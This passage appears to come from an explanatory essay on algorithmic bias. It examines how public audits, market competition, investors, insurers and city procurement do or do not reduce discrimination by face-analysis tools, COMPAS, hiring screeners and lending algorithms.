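Still, the audit is the more natural explanation. All three companies replaced their products soon after the bad publicity, and Microsoft explained in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing to get comparable results across skin tones. Amazon and Kairos could also have read *Gender Shades*. If the information alone had been enough, they would probably have acted on it too, so being named in the results seems to matter. Five companies are too few to be sure. A better test would audit a dozen companies, publish the names of a randomly chosen half, and retest them all a year later.

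### COMPAS and the vendor that disagreed

COMPAS is a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions, none of which asks about race. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of how the tool performed in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* told the story through individual defendants, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* set out the method.

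Because the reporters could not query the tool as Buolamwini and Gebru had queried the face products, they used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They then matched the scores to later criminal records. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new charge within two years as reoffending.

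COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (44.9%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23.5%). Among defendants who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis before publication and later issued a technical report, *Response to ProPublica*, which rejects the finding of racial bias. The company argued that the reporters' statistics ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend, and that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures partly supported the company. Of the defendants with higher scores, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white went on to reoffend. ProPublica replied that the disparity lay in the incorrect predictions. Both sides'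 arithmetic was roughly right. They reached different conclusions because their measures of fairness generally conflict when groups reoffend at different rates.

Customers kept using COMPAS. Wisconsin used it throughout its prison system, and the Wisconsin Department of Corrections answered the news reports with a fact sheet, *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, that stressed its commitment to evidence-based practice. In July 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled on a challenge that a defendant, Eric Loomis, had filed before the investigation appeared. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), judges could keep considering the scores but could not use them to determine how severe a sentence should be.

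Five years later Julia Angwin, who had led the investigation, wrote in The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) that such tools were still popular in criminal justice. Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) evaluates the tool for a New Mexico jail that uses it to decide how securely to house inmates. Severson says hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, but the works he cites for that date from 2009 and 2019. The weights in its formula remain secret. Some counties may have dropped COMPAS or decided against buying it because of the investigation, but it remains in use.

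It is harder to say whether Broward's defendants would have been better off without COMPAS. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than 10,000 of the county's court records from before and after it adopted the tool. They estimate that the scores reduced confinement for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between them. Dropping the tool might therefore have narrowed the gap while confining more people of both races. The estimate calls for some caution because a comparison over time can pick up other changes in the courts, and because the sheriff's office had told ProPublica that Broward did not use risk scores in sentencing.

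### Audits of language models in hiring

Employers can now use a language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, to read applications. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the role of a human resources manager. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

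The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names. Out of 24,024 pairs, it approved only the white candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 2.12% of all pairs, is larger than the gap of 1.6 percentage points that a field experiment had found in human-run hiring at 108 of the largest American companies.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in a small model from Meta, although two of the nine results would not be significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of models. The gap between the sexes also reversed, from 1.92 points in favour of men in GPT-3.5-turbo to 5.80 in favour of women in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

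Gao and colleagues record no response from any of the developers. They think the most likely cause of the reversal is a change in the training developers use to adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, but they did not test this. Earlier audits may have prompted that change, or the developers may have made it for other reasons. The reversal also shows that a company can overcorrect, because a screener that prefers Black applicants to others with identical qualifications still treats people differently by race.

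Other recent audits suggest that results depend heavily on how the auditor asks. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with protected castes. But when they asked a model to choose between two résumés, its choice depended on their order. They also cite a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the effects of order and of ties were comparable to the demographic effects the auditors were trying to measure. An auditor who always put the Black applicant's résumé first could mistake an effect of order for a racial preference.

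Averages can hide differences here, as they did for faces. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues that found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's names. Gao and colleagues averaged their race gaps over men and women, so their results could hide a similar penalty.

The wording of the job advertisement also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of models anyone can download, inclusive language in an advertisement led the models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. The effect depended on explicit labels for each candidate's group, which few real résumés contain. Even so, the same company could pass or fail an audit depending on which advertisements the auditor used.

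### When does exposure work?

The argument for relying on exposure has four premises:

1. Outsiders can measure the harm.
2. Customers or the public care enough about it to cost the company something.
3. The company is able to fix it.
4. The fix also helps people who were not in the test.

If all four conditions hold, a published audit can reduce discrimination without a statute. The face products come closest to meeting them, and COMPAS fails at least two.

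Buolamwini and Gebru could easily test the companies' systems because anyone could upload a photograph. ProPublica relied on public records, and picked Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records rules. Private employers have no such duty to release their records. Gao and colleagues could test the language models directly, but a commercial screening product may add its own instructions, filters and cut-offs. They mention a lawsuit that accuses Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, of discrimination, but their audit could not show how Workday's product behaves. Angwin admits that her reporters can't always get data that definitively shows how an algorithm works.

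An auditor of the résumé screener would face the same obstacle. She could send the employer fictitious applications, but the field experiment on large American companies needed about 83,000 of them. She also couldn't tell from outside whether the software or a recruiter had rejected an application.

Even a well-measured harm may not bother the people who pay for the product. Customers who buy face software want it to work on every face, so the errors that *Gender Shades* reported were defects for them too. Broward County adopted COMPAS to relieve an overcrowded jail. An official there told ProPublica that the tool cost about $22,000 a year and that the county liked its simple charts. The defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated as dangerous were not its customers, and neither are the applicants whom a résumé screener rejects. The official said the county would look closely at ProPublica's findings,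 but the county had little commercial reason to act on them.

The facial-analysis companies could also reduce bias without losing accuracy, since recognising more women correctly made the whole product better. But Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a risk score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out lowers accuracy. His company also did not accept that it had anything to fix. Sometimes the remedy is outside the model, as when Airbnb and Facebook changed their products after outsiders exposed discrimination on them.

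The last premise is the weakest, because publishing a test shows the company what it has to pass. Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies on the same 1,270 parliamentarians, a test set that Buolamwini and Gebru had offered for download. A company could have tuned its product to those faces, or to similar well-lit official portraits, without making it more accurate on a blurred snapshot of a woman. The large falls in error are therefore good evidence that the products improved on the test set, but weaker evidence that they improved for other people.

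A fix for one task also does not carry over to another. Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing whether a face is female. *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found face recognition error rates ten to a hundred times higher for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, depending on the algorithm. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a photograph of someone else.

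An auditor can make this kind of narrow fix harder by keeping some of her test cases secret and writing new ones for each round. For language models, she could vary the advertisements and the order of candidates as well as the names. She would also have to repeat the audit regularly, because the newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026 and developers have released several generations since.

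## Competition, customers, investors and insurers

Market pressure on AI bias is a change in prices, sales, or the cost of capital or insurance that results from a system's bias. The developer of the résumé screener faces market pressure if it loses a contract because the screener's impact ratio is 0.6. A hostile newspaper article counts only if it leads customers to leave or investors to demand better terms. Counties and prisons kept paying for COMPAS through years of criticism. Embarrassment may still influence the people who work at a firm, but that is the effect of a norm, since the firm's finances have not changed.

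The most optimistic argument for markets is that biased firms make less money than unbiased ones and eventually lose to them, even if nobody is embarrassed by the bias.

### Becker's argument that prejudice is expensive

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker described some employers as having a "taste for discrimination", meaning that they will give up profit to avoid employing people from a particular group. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, summarises his conclusion that competition between firms would drive discrimination out of the marketplace over the long run.

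Suppose a worker from group B would produce goods worth 100 and cost 90 in wages. An employer with no prejudice hires her and makes 10. An employer with a 20% distaste for group B acts as if her wage were a fifth higher:

90 × 1.2 = 108

Since 108 is more than 100, the prejudiced employer turns her away and loses the 10 he would have made. A rival hires her and earns that 10 instead. The rival can then cut prices or expand, and the prejudiced employer has to stop discriminating, accept a lower income or close.

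The argument that competition erodes discrimination depends on several conditions. Some rivals must be less prejudiced than the discriminating employer, and they must be able to enter the market. The Open University's course material on the subject explains that competition will not erode discrimination where large barriers keep new firms out. Customers must not share the prejudice either. According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*, Becker himself recognized that an employer who isn't racist may have customers who refuse to deal with Black staff. Somebody must also know how much a worker facing discrimination would produce.

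There is some direct evidence that prejudice costs employers money. In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Pager (2016) followed up on employers whose hiring she had tested in a field experiment, and found that those that had discriminated were less likely to be in business six years later. The result fits Becker's theory, but it also fits the explanation that badly run firms both discriminate and fail.

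The résumé screener has learned the tastes of the recruiters who supplied its training data, and the employer's owners may not share them. The owners could be losing good workers from group B because of the dislikes of people who left the company years ago. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, expect firms to want less bias even without fines, lawsuits or bad publicity, because firms have commercial reasons to want accurate predictions. They think the obstacles are mostly practical, such as a lack of awareness or expertise. They argue that if regulators, vendors and activists make debiasing easy, firms will do it, although perhaps not as their first priority.

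### Statistical discrimination can pay

Cowgill and Tucker use "bias" in Becker's sense. A hiring process is biased if the last man and the last woman hired differ in productivity, because the firm could then gain by hiring more of one sex and fewer of the other. They concede a limit to the whole argument: "Although bias-reduction is profitable, other conceptions of fairness are not."

Statistical discrimination is the main case where profit and fairness conflict. An employer with no dislike of any group judges individuals by their group's average because the average helps predict what they will produce. Suppose again that a worker costs 90. Every applicant from group A produces 100. In group B, half produce 104 and half produce 72, perhaps because only half could get good training, and the employer can't tell the two halves apart by their résumés. Group B's average is 88, which is less than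 a worker costs.

An employer who can't tell the two halves of group B apart makes 10 on each hire from group A and loses 2, on average, on each hire from group B. He therefore rejects everyone from group B, including people who are better than anyone he hires. A rival who hired at random from both groups would be fairer but make less money, so competition now puts the fairer firm at a disadvantage.

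Better information can reverse this. Suppose a test identifies the strong half of group B. The employer has to test two people, on average, to find one who produces 104. If each test costs 1, that worker yields a profit of 104 − 90 − 2 = 12, compared with 10 for a worker from group A, so a profit-seeking employer will start testing. If each test costs 3, the profit falls to 8 and the employer goes back to hiring from group A. Here, a small difference in the cost of testing determines whether the market helps group B or shuts it out.

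CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, states that competition between decision-makers with different tastes weakens discrimination that comes from taste. It adds that economists understand much less about how to reduce statistical discrimination, other than by providing better information.

Removing postcodes that stand in for group membership can make the screener less accurate, so a competitor that keeps them can advertise better predictions. Cowgill and Tucker are right that firms want accuracy, but here the postcodes that improve accuracy also lower the impact ratio.

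Cowgill and Tucker acknowledge that even perfectly accurate, unbiased predictions can become self-fulfilling. In one example, employers reject group B because fewer of its members had good training. Rejected applicants miss the training that comes with a job, and young people in group B have less reason to pay for courses that employers will ignore. Next year's model predicts lower productivity for group B and is again correct. No employer can profitably break this cycle alone, because much of the benefit of training a worker may go to the next firm that hires her.

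Often a hiring tool's predictions are accurate only for a measure that is itself biased. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) describe several sources of such bias in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*. Racial and gender stereotypes can lower the ratings that supervisors give to women and Black employees. Employers may prefer applicants with an easy commute, although discrimination has shaped where people live and where public transport runs. A screener that predicted supervisors' ratings perfectly would look excellent in a sales presentation, but it would reproduce any bias in those ratings.

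### What happened in mortgage lending

Mortgages offer a good test of these theories because lenders keep detailed records, many now use algorithms, and a government-backed body often bears the risk of default. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used that last feature in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored enterprises that buy American mortgages, charge lenders for their guarantee according to a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the property's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pose the same credit risk to the lender, so credit risk can't explain why one pays more than the other.

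Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The difference cost them over $450 million a year. Algorithms did not remove it. Fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely heavily on software, had a similar gap to other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gap was smaller on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration from 2009 to 2015, and on refinancings it insured in 2018 and 2019. These findings are more qualified than the widely repeated claim in the team's 2019 working paper that fintech lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders.

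A lender can charge one group more without disliking that group, if its members compare fewer offers or have fewer lenders nearby. By Becker's argument, a rival should then undercut the lender, but borrowers who don't compare offers won't find the cheaper loan. Part of an apparent gap in rates between groups can also come from borrowers' choices, because some pay an upfront fee in exchange for a lower rate.

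The evidence on rejections is more disputed. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that lenders rejected minority applicants 7 to 10 percentage points more often. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) object that this estimate ignores credit scores, which were over 40 points lower for the average Black applicant than for the average white one. They used confidential records from 2018 and 2019 that included credit scores, debts and the recommendations of the government's automated underwriting systems, which can't use race. Lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. But among applicants who were similar on all these measures, the gap was 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A famous study from the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 percentage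 points.

Even the unexplained racial gap in loan rejections may not be discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues ranked lenders by how often they rejected white applicants with given characteristics. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained racial gaps and the most lenient had almost none, which suggests that the strict lenders were reacting to risks missing from the data, such as low savings. Unexplained racial differences in interest rates were only one or two hundredths of a percentage point.

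Bhutta and colleagues' results give Becker less support than one might expect from such small gaps. If competition had closed the gaps, discrimination should be worse where a few lenders dominate the local market, but the researchers found no clear evidence of that, or of smaller gaps at fintech lenders. They suggest instead that lenders now comply better with fair lending law, and describe the mortgage market as perhaps unique in how heavily the government regulates and watches it. They looked only for disparate treatment. A strict rule that a lender applies to everyone could still have an unjustified disparate impact, especially where the government carries most of the risk.

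### Automation helped some borrowers and accuracy might hurt others

Automation had a much larger effect on lending to small businesses in the pandemic. In 2020 the US government launched the Paycheck Protection Program, which paid private lenders to issue loans and guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders faced no credit risk. They had more applications than they could handle and had to choose whom to serve first. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied small banks that handed their paperwork to an outside software provider during the program. The share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, compared with similar banks that did not use the provider.

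Some of this effect came from cost, because software made small loans worth processing and Black-owned firms tended to need small loans. But the effect persisted among similar firms and was larger in places with more racial animus, which points to prejudice in the human process the software replaced. Separate data came from an online marketplace that sent applications to lenders more or less at random. There, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from a conventional lender, but equally likely to get one from a fintech lender.

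This is close to what Becker would predict, except that the banks bought software to get through a backlog, and no customer or investor had to penalise them for bias first. The software automated tasks like checking payrolls and did not predict who would default, so the result provides little evidence about models that score people.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues applied Becker's profit test to about 80,000 personal loans that an American fintech platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn roughly the same return. A group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to the risk they posed, women were paying too much and Black borrowers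 too little.

Coots and colleagues trace the gaps to errors in predicting default. They could not see the platform's own risk scores, so they built a model from the same data, without race or gender. It slightly overestimated the risk of lending to women and clearly underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. They had to infer each borrower's race and gender from names and addresses. A profit test also can't detect discrimination against people who never got a loan.

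Under Becker's theory, a rival lender would notice that women were overpaying and offer them lower rates. The obvious way to do this is to add gender to the model, which US fair lending law forbids. The law also protects Black borrowers, whom a perfectly competitive lender would charge more than this lender did. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race and gender would raise the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points, but lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

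### The people a screener rejects are not its customers

Borrowers at least pay the lender and can go elsewhere if they find a better offer, but job applicants don't pay for the tool that screens them. The employer buys it, although its mistakes mostly harm the applicants.

The employer has no reason to spend much on preventing wrongful rejections, because each one usually costs it little. Fabris and colleagues report that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, so the employer has many others to choose from. Suppose the screener rejects a woman from group B who would have produced 102, and the employer instead hires a man from group A who produces 100 for the same wage of 90. The employer loses 2, while the woman loses the wage of 90, less whatever she can earn elsewhere.

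The employer is unlikely to discover that it has lost good applicants in any case. A bad hire misses deadlines and annoys colleagues, so the employer learns that the screener was wrong to let him through. But the screener rejected 1,520 of the 2,000 applicants, and the employer will never see any of them at work. Retraining the model on the people it hired doesn't help, because their records contain no evidence about the rest. An employer could find out by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, though few will want to pay recruiters to interview people the software has rejected.

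Applicants know even less, since each sees only her own rejection and may not know which company made the software. In a tight labour market, employers that use the software might struggle to fill jobs if enough people in group B stopped applying to them. But applicants would need to know which employers to avoid and have enough other offers to be choosy.

Pressure from buyers is strongest when a buyer has its own reason to care about applicants. It might fear a lawsuit, want staff who resemble its customers, or be a public body that answers to voters.

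### When many employers use the same screener

In Becker's account, a worker rejected by one employer does well in the end because another judges her differently. That may not happen if many employers use the same screening tool. According to the CCC workshop report, mistakes that used to be idiosyncratic, such as one recruiter's dislike of an accent, become systematic when an algorithm makes them at scale.

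Suppose everyone applies to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 70% of applicants from group A and 82% from group B, as the invented screener does. If the employers decide independently, an applicant from group B has a 13.7% chance (0.82¹⁰) of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same screener with the same cut-off, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so that chance rises to 82%.

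| Chance of at least one interview | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent employers | 97.2% | 86.3% | 0.89 |
| Ten employers sharing one screener | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |

Each employer's impact ratio is 0.6 in both rows, so an auditor who tested employers one at a time would find no difference between the rows. Real employers' decisions are never fully independent, because a weak résumé does badly everywhere, so the figures for separate recruiters would fall between the two.

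Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that competition can lead firms to adopt the same algorithm even when it hurts them. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Yet together they hire worse people than if both had kept their own judgement, because firms that judge applicants separately can catch mistakes that a shared algorithm would repeat. The result doesn't depend on prejudice or on applicants belonging to different groups.

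*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, compares how often several models all fail the same individual with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. In the experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Even a market with many vendors may have a good deal of such sharing. Fabris and colleagues cite a count of over 250 AI tools for human resources, but many could be built on the same few language models or trained on similar records of past hiring.

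In principle, an employer could cheaply hire good workers whom every other employer rejects. But it would have to know which of the rejected applicants were good, and trust its own judgement over a score that all its competitors accept. If the screener is right about most people, that employer will often be wrong.

### Do investors penalise bias?

If investors expected bias to lead to lawsuits or lost sales, they might pay less for a developer's shares, which would raise its cost of capital. Investors can also press managers directly through shareholder proposals, but these are usually advisory, so a company can ignore even one that passes.

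In 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about its face recognition service, after outside audits had found that the company's face-analysis software had higher error rates for darker-skinned women. A proposal to stop selling the service to governments, unless the board concluded that it posed no risk to civil rights, won about 2% of the vote. A proposal for an independent study of those risks won about 27%. Amazon kept selling the service to the police until June 2020, when it announced a pause during nationwide protests over police violence. The protests seem more likely than the votes to have caused the pause.

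Later proposals have mostly asked for information about AI in general. In 2024 the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it, and named discrimination in personnel decisions among its concerns. The proposals won about 37% and 43% of the vote respectively, which is high for resolutions that management opposed. In 2025 Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal about how the company obtains data for AI, which concerns privacy and copyright more than bias. Activist investors now push in both directions. At the same meeting, another proposal called on Apple to abolish its diversity programmes, and shareholders overwhelmingly rejected it.

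Companies can also block shareholder proposals more easily than before. For the season from October 2025 to September 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped giving its view on most company requests to leave a proposal off the ballot, leaving companies largely to rely on their own judgement.

None of these votes penalized a company for a particular disparity. A developer with an impact ratio of 0.6 and one with a ratio of 0.95 could publish equally polished reports on AI ethics. At a company of Apple's size, any one biased product also puts too little revenue at risk to move the share price much. A start-up that sells only résumé screeners is more exposed, but its investors are venture capital funds that hold no public shareholder votes.

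### Do insurers?

Insurers are better placed than shareholders to price bias, since pricing risk is their business. American employers usually insure against discrimination claims through employment practices liability policies. For example, an insurer might estimate that an employer using the screener has a 1% chance each year of a claim costing $2 million, and that the chance would fall to 0.4% if the impact ratio rose to 0.8. The expected annual cost would then fall from $20,000 to $8,000. If the insurer passed on the saving, the employer could cut its premium by $12,000 a year by fixing or replacing the screener.

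To offer that discount, the insurer would need to see selection rates by group and know how they relate to claims. Few legal claims about hiring software have reached a final judgment, so insurers have little history to work from. If the premium depends only on the size of the workforce, the industry and past claims, the employer pays the same however much its selection rates differ between groups. Insurance then weakens the employer's incentive to reduce bias, because it covers the cost of a lawsuit.

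Recent changes to insurance policy terms have mostly been towards excluding AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

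The Verisk clauses will probably make little difference to the screener. General liability policies rarely cover hiring discrimination, and software that only scores résumés isn't generative AI. The Berkley exclusion could matter more, because a developer sued by an applicant may turn to its professional liability policy. But it would apply equally to a screener with a ratio of 0.6 and one with a ratio of 1.0. Such an exclusion makes all AI more expensive to use without giving anyone a reason to make it fairer. It might even lead an employer to go back to using the recruiters whose preferences the screener learned.

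Some insurers sell cover for AI instead of excluding it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If performance is measured by overall accuracy, a tool could meet its target while failing one group, as the face-analysis products in *Gender Shades* did. A policy whose premium reflected the risk of bias would have to specify the groups and how bias is measured, and the insurer would want to test the tool before covering it.

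Insurance would also depend on legal liability, because an employer buys cover in case a court orders it to compensate rejected applicants. Legal action can also affect firms that aren't its target. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) found that after discrimination settlements, the lenders involved rejected fewer Black applicants, with signs of a spillover to other banks in the same city.

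## Government purchasing

A city government that uses the résumé screener to hire its own staff has more reason than a private employer to care about how the screener treats group B. Some of the applicants the city rejects are voters, and its officials have to account for how they spend public money.

Governments buy most of their AI from private companies, through a process called public procurement. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2025) cites a US senator's statement that federal agencies bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Five of the seven cities in the study had no capacity to build their own. Such cities can influence an AI system mainly by deciding what to buy and on what terms.

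### From the first request to the last payment

Suppose a city's personnel department wants help sorting job applications. If officials ask for software that ranks applicants as the city's recruiters would, it will be built to reproduce the recruiters' preferences. They could instead ask for a tool that predicts job performance after a year, or decide that a structured questionnaire would be enough without AI.

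The city then publishes a request for proposals, which describes what it needs and invites vendors to bid. In the request, the city can require vendors to report each group's selection rate and describe the training data. It can also exclude any product with an impact ratio below 0.8.

A committee scores the bids. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how ten employees in her city had given each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. Adding fairness to the criteria may not be enough, because a low price can make up for a poor fairness score. Suppose a city awards up to 40 points for price, 40 for features and 20 for fairness. A cheap screener with a ratio of 0.6 gets 40 for price, 35 for features and 5 for fairness, a total of 80. It beats a rival with a ratio of 0.9 that gets 28, 33 and 18,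 a total of 79. A minimum ratio above 0.6 would have excluded the cheaper screener before the committee looked at its price.

The contract makes the vendor's promises binding. It can set a minimum impact ratio, give the city a right to audit the software, and require a new test after each update. It can also specify who pays if a rejected applicant sues.

Before making the final payment, the city can run an acceptance test on its own past applications, if it has enough of them and knows each applicant's group. With 50 applicants from each group, the screener might advance 15 from group A and 9 from group B. Group B's rate is 0.6 times group A's, but a gap of six people could easily be chance. If the screener instead advanced 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of 1,000 from group B, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

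Testing the software before it affects real applicants also has a legal advantage. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding exam results, but said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Once the software is in use, the city can recalculate the ratio after each round of hiring, since both the software and the pool of applicants change. If the ratio falls and the vendor won't fix it, the city can withhold payment or end the contract. This threat is weak if the city has no other way to process next month's applications. A large private employer could take most of the same steps, though it doesn't have to publish its call for bids.

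### The case for buying power

Reformers hope that governments can change the whole market through their purchases. Their argument assumes that the buyer is large enough for a developer to prefer fixing its product to losing the sale. It also assumes that the buyer can demand evidence about bias, that its staff can tell good evidence from bad, and that it will refuse to buy when the evidence is poor or missing. If so, the developer improves the screener to win the contract, then probably sells the improved version to everyone because maintaining two versions costs more. If any of these assumptions fails, a city can complete the entire process and still end up with a ratio of 0.6.

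Two studies provide evidence on these assumptions. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in technology or innovation departments. They also read the cities' available purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. They found the cities through their own contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more expertise than a typical town.

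*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, created the form to help its members judge what they were buying. The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the answers on a three-point transparency scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group.

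### Big budgets, small purchases

Even a city with a large budget may buy much of its AI in amounts too small to attract scrutiny. Below a certain price, which varies by city, employees can pay with a government card without inviting bids or negotiating a contract. One IT director told Johnson and colleagues that his department knew little about such purchases. Other departments "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without adding terms. Cities can also get AI for free, as when Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift.

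Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI by routes like these. They relied on interviews and did not count purchases, so the exact share is unknown. But strict requirements in a city's call for bids don't help group B if a recruiter can buy a cheap chatbot subscription on the vendor's standard terms and use it to rank applicants.

Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. In one city the review was part of a central purchasing system, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI the city acquired. Few of the other cities had centralised their purchasing as much.

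Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already depends on. Employees described struggling to switch off these features in their office software. In these cases, even a big city is a minor customer of a very large company.

Cities can gain some bargaining power by acting together. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, and in practice vendors must now complete a FactSheet to join it or sell to its members. The coalition also offers standard contract terms on matters such as auditing and responding to failures. Most of the cities interviewed planned to adopt only the parts they thought most important, so a vendor could still face different demands in each city.

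### Vendors answer the easy questions

The FactSheets were most informative about a product's purpose, on which 16 of the 39 received the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, meaning they disclosed little or nothing relevant. One vendor wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images", without describing the images. Another ten were somewhat more informative. The maker of a tool for reviewing permits, for example, said it had used municipalities' past project files, but didn't name the municipalities. A city needs this kind of detail to know whether a model learned from people like its own residents.

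The FactSheets were equally unclear about performance. In 21 of the 39, vendors gave no results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not compare products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with a business benefit, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. Even a product that is 90% accurate overall can be much less accurate for one group, as *Gender Shades* showed for face analysis.

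Three of the 19 city employees said vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group or similar categories. Vendors often justified such refusals by claiming the information was their intellectual property.

The vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for disclosing little. They feared that competitors would use public records laws to get whatever they sent to a government. One vendor described its methods as "our edge". Vendors also have reason to withhold a poor figure for one group, since it could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. And many vendors build their products on another company's language model and can't find out what went into its training.

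This last reason is a better excuse for not disclosing training data than for not disclosing results. Even if another company trained the underlying model, the vendor can run test applications through its finished product and count how many from each group advance.

Kuehnert and colleagues suggest treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", and the city could follow up by asking what the reviewers do. One privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers in good faith because it trusted her city not to use them against it. Some vendors also thought that openness won them business. Vendors may therefore tell a serious customer more in private than they wrote in the 39 FactSheets. The researchers didn't track whether such conversations led to less biased products, and they advise the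 coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone. They expect that governments will also need independent audits, trial runs or tests of their own.

### Who can read the evidence?

A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but didn't know what counted as a good value. A procurement specialist admitted she didn't really know what the risks of AI were. When officials can't assess a product directly, they often rely on security or management certificates, which may not cover bias.

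The GovAI Coalition mainly checks that FactSheets are complete, and leaves each government to interpret the answers. Reformers have let cities set their own thresholds because cities differ in how much risk they will accept. But several employees wanted to be given a specific threshold. The four-fifths rule provides a crude one for hiring tools, but there is no equally familiar threshold for a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefits.

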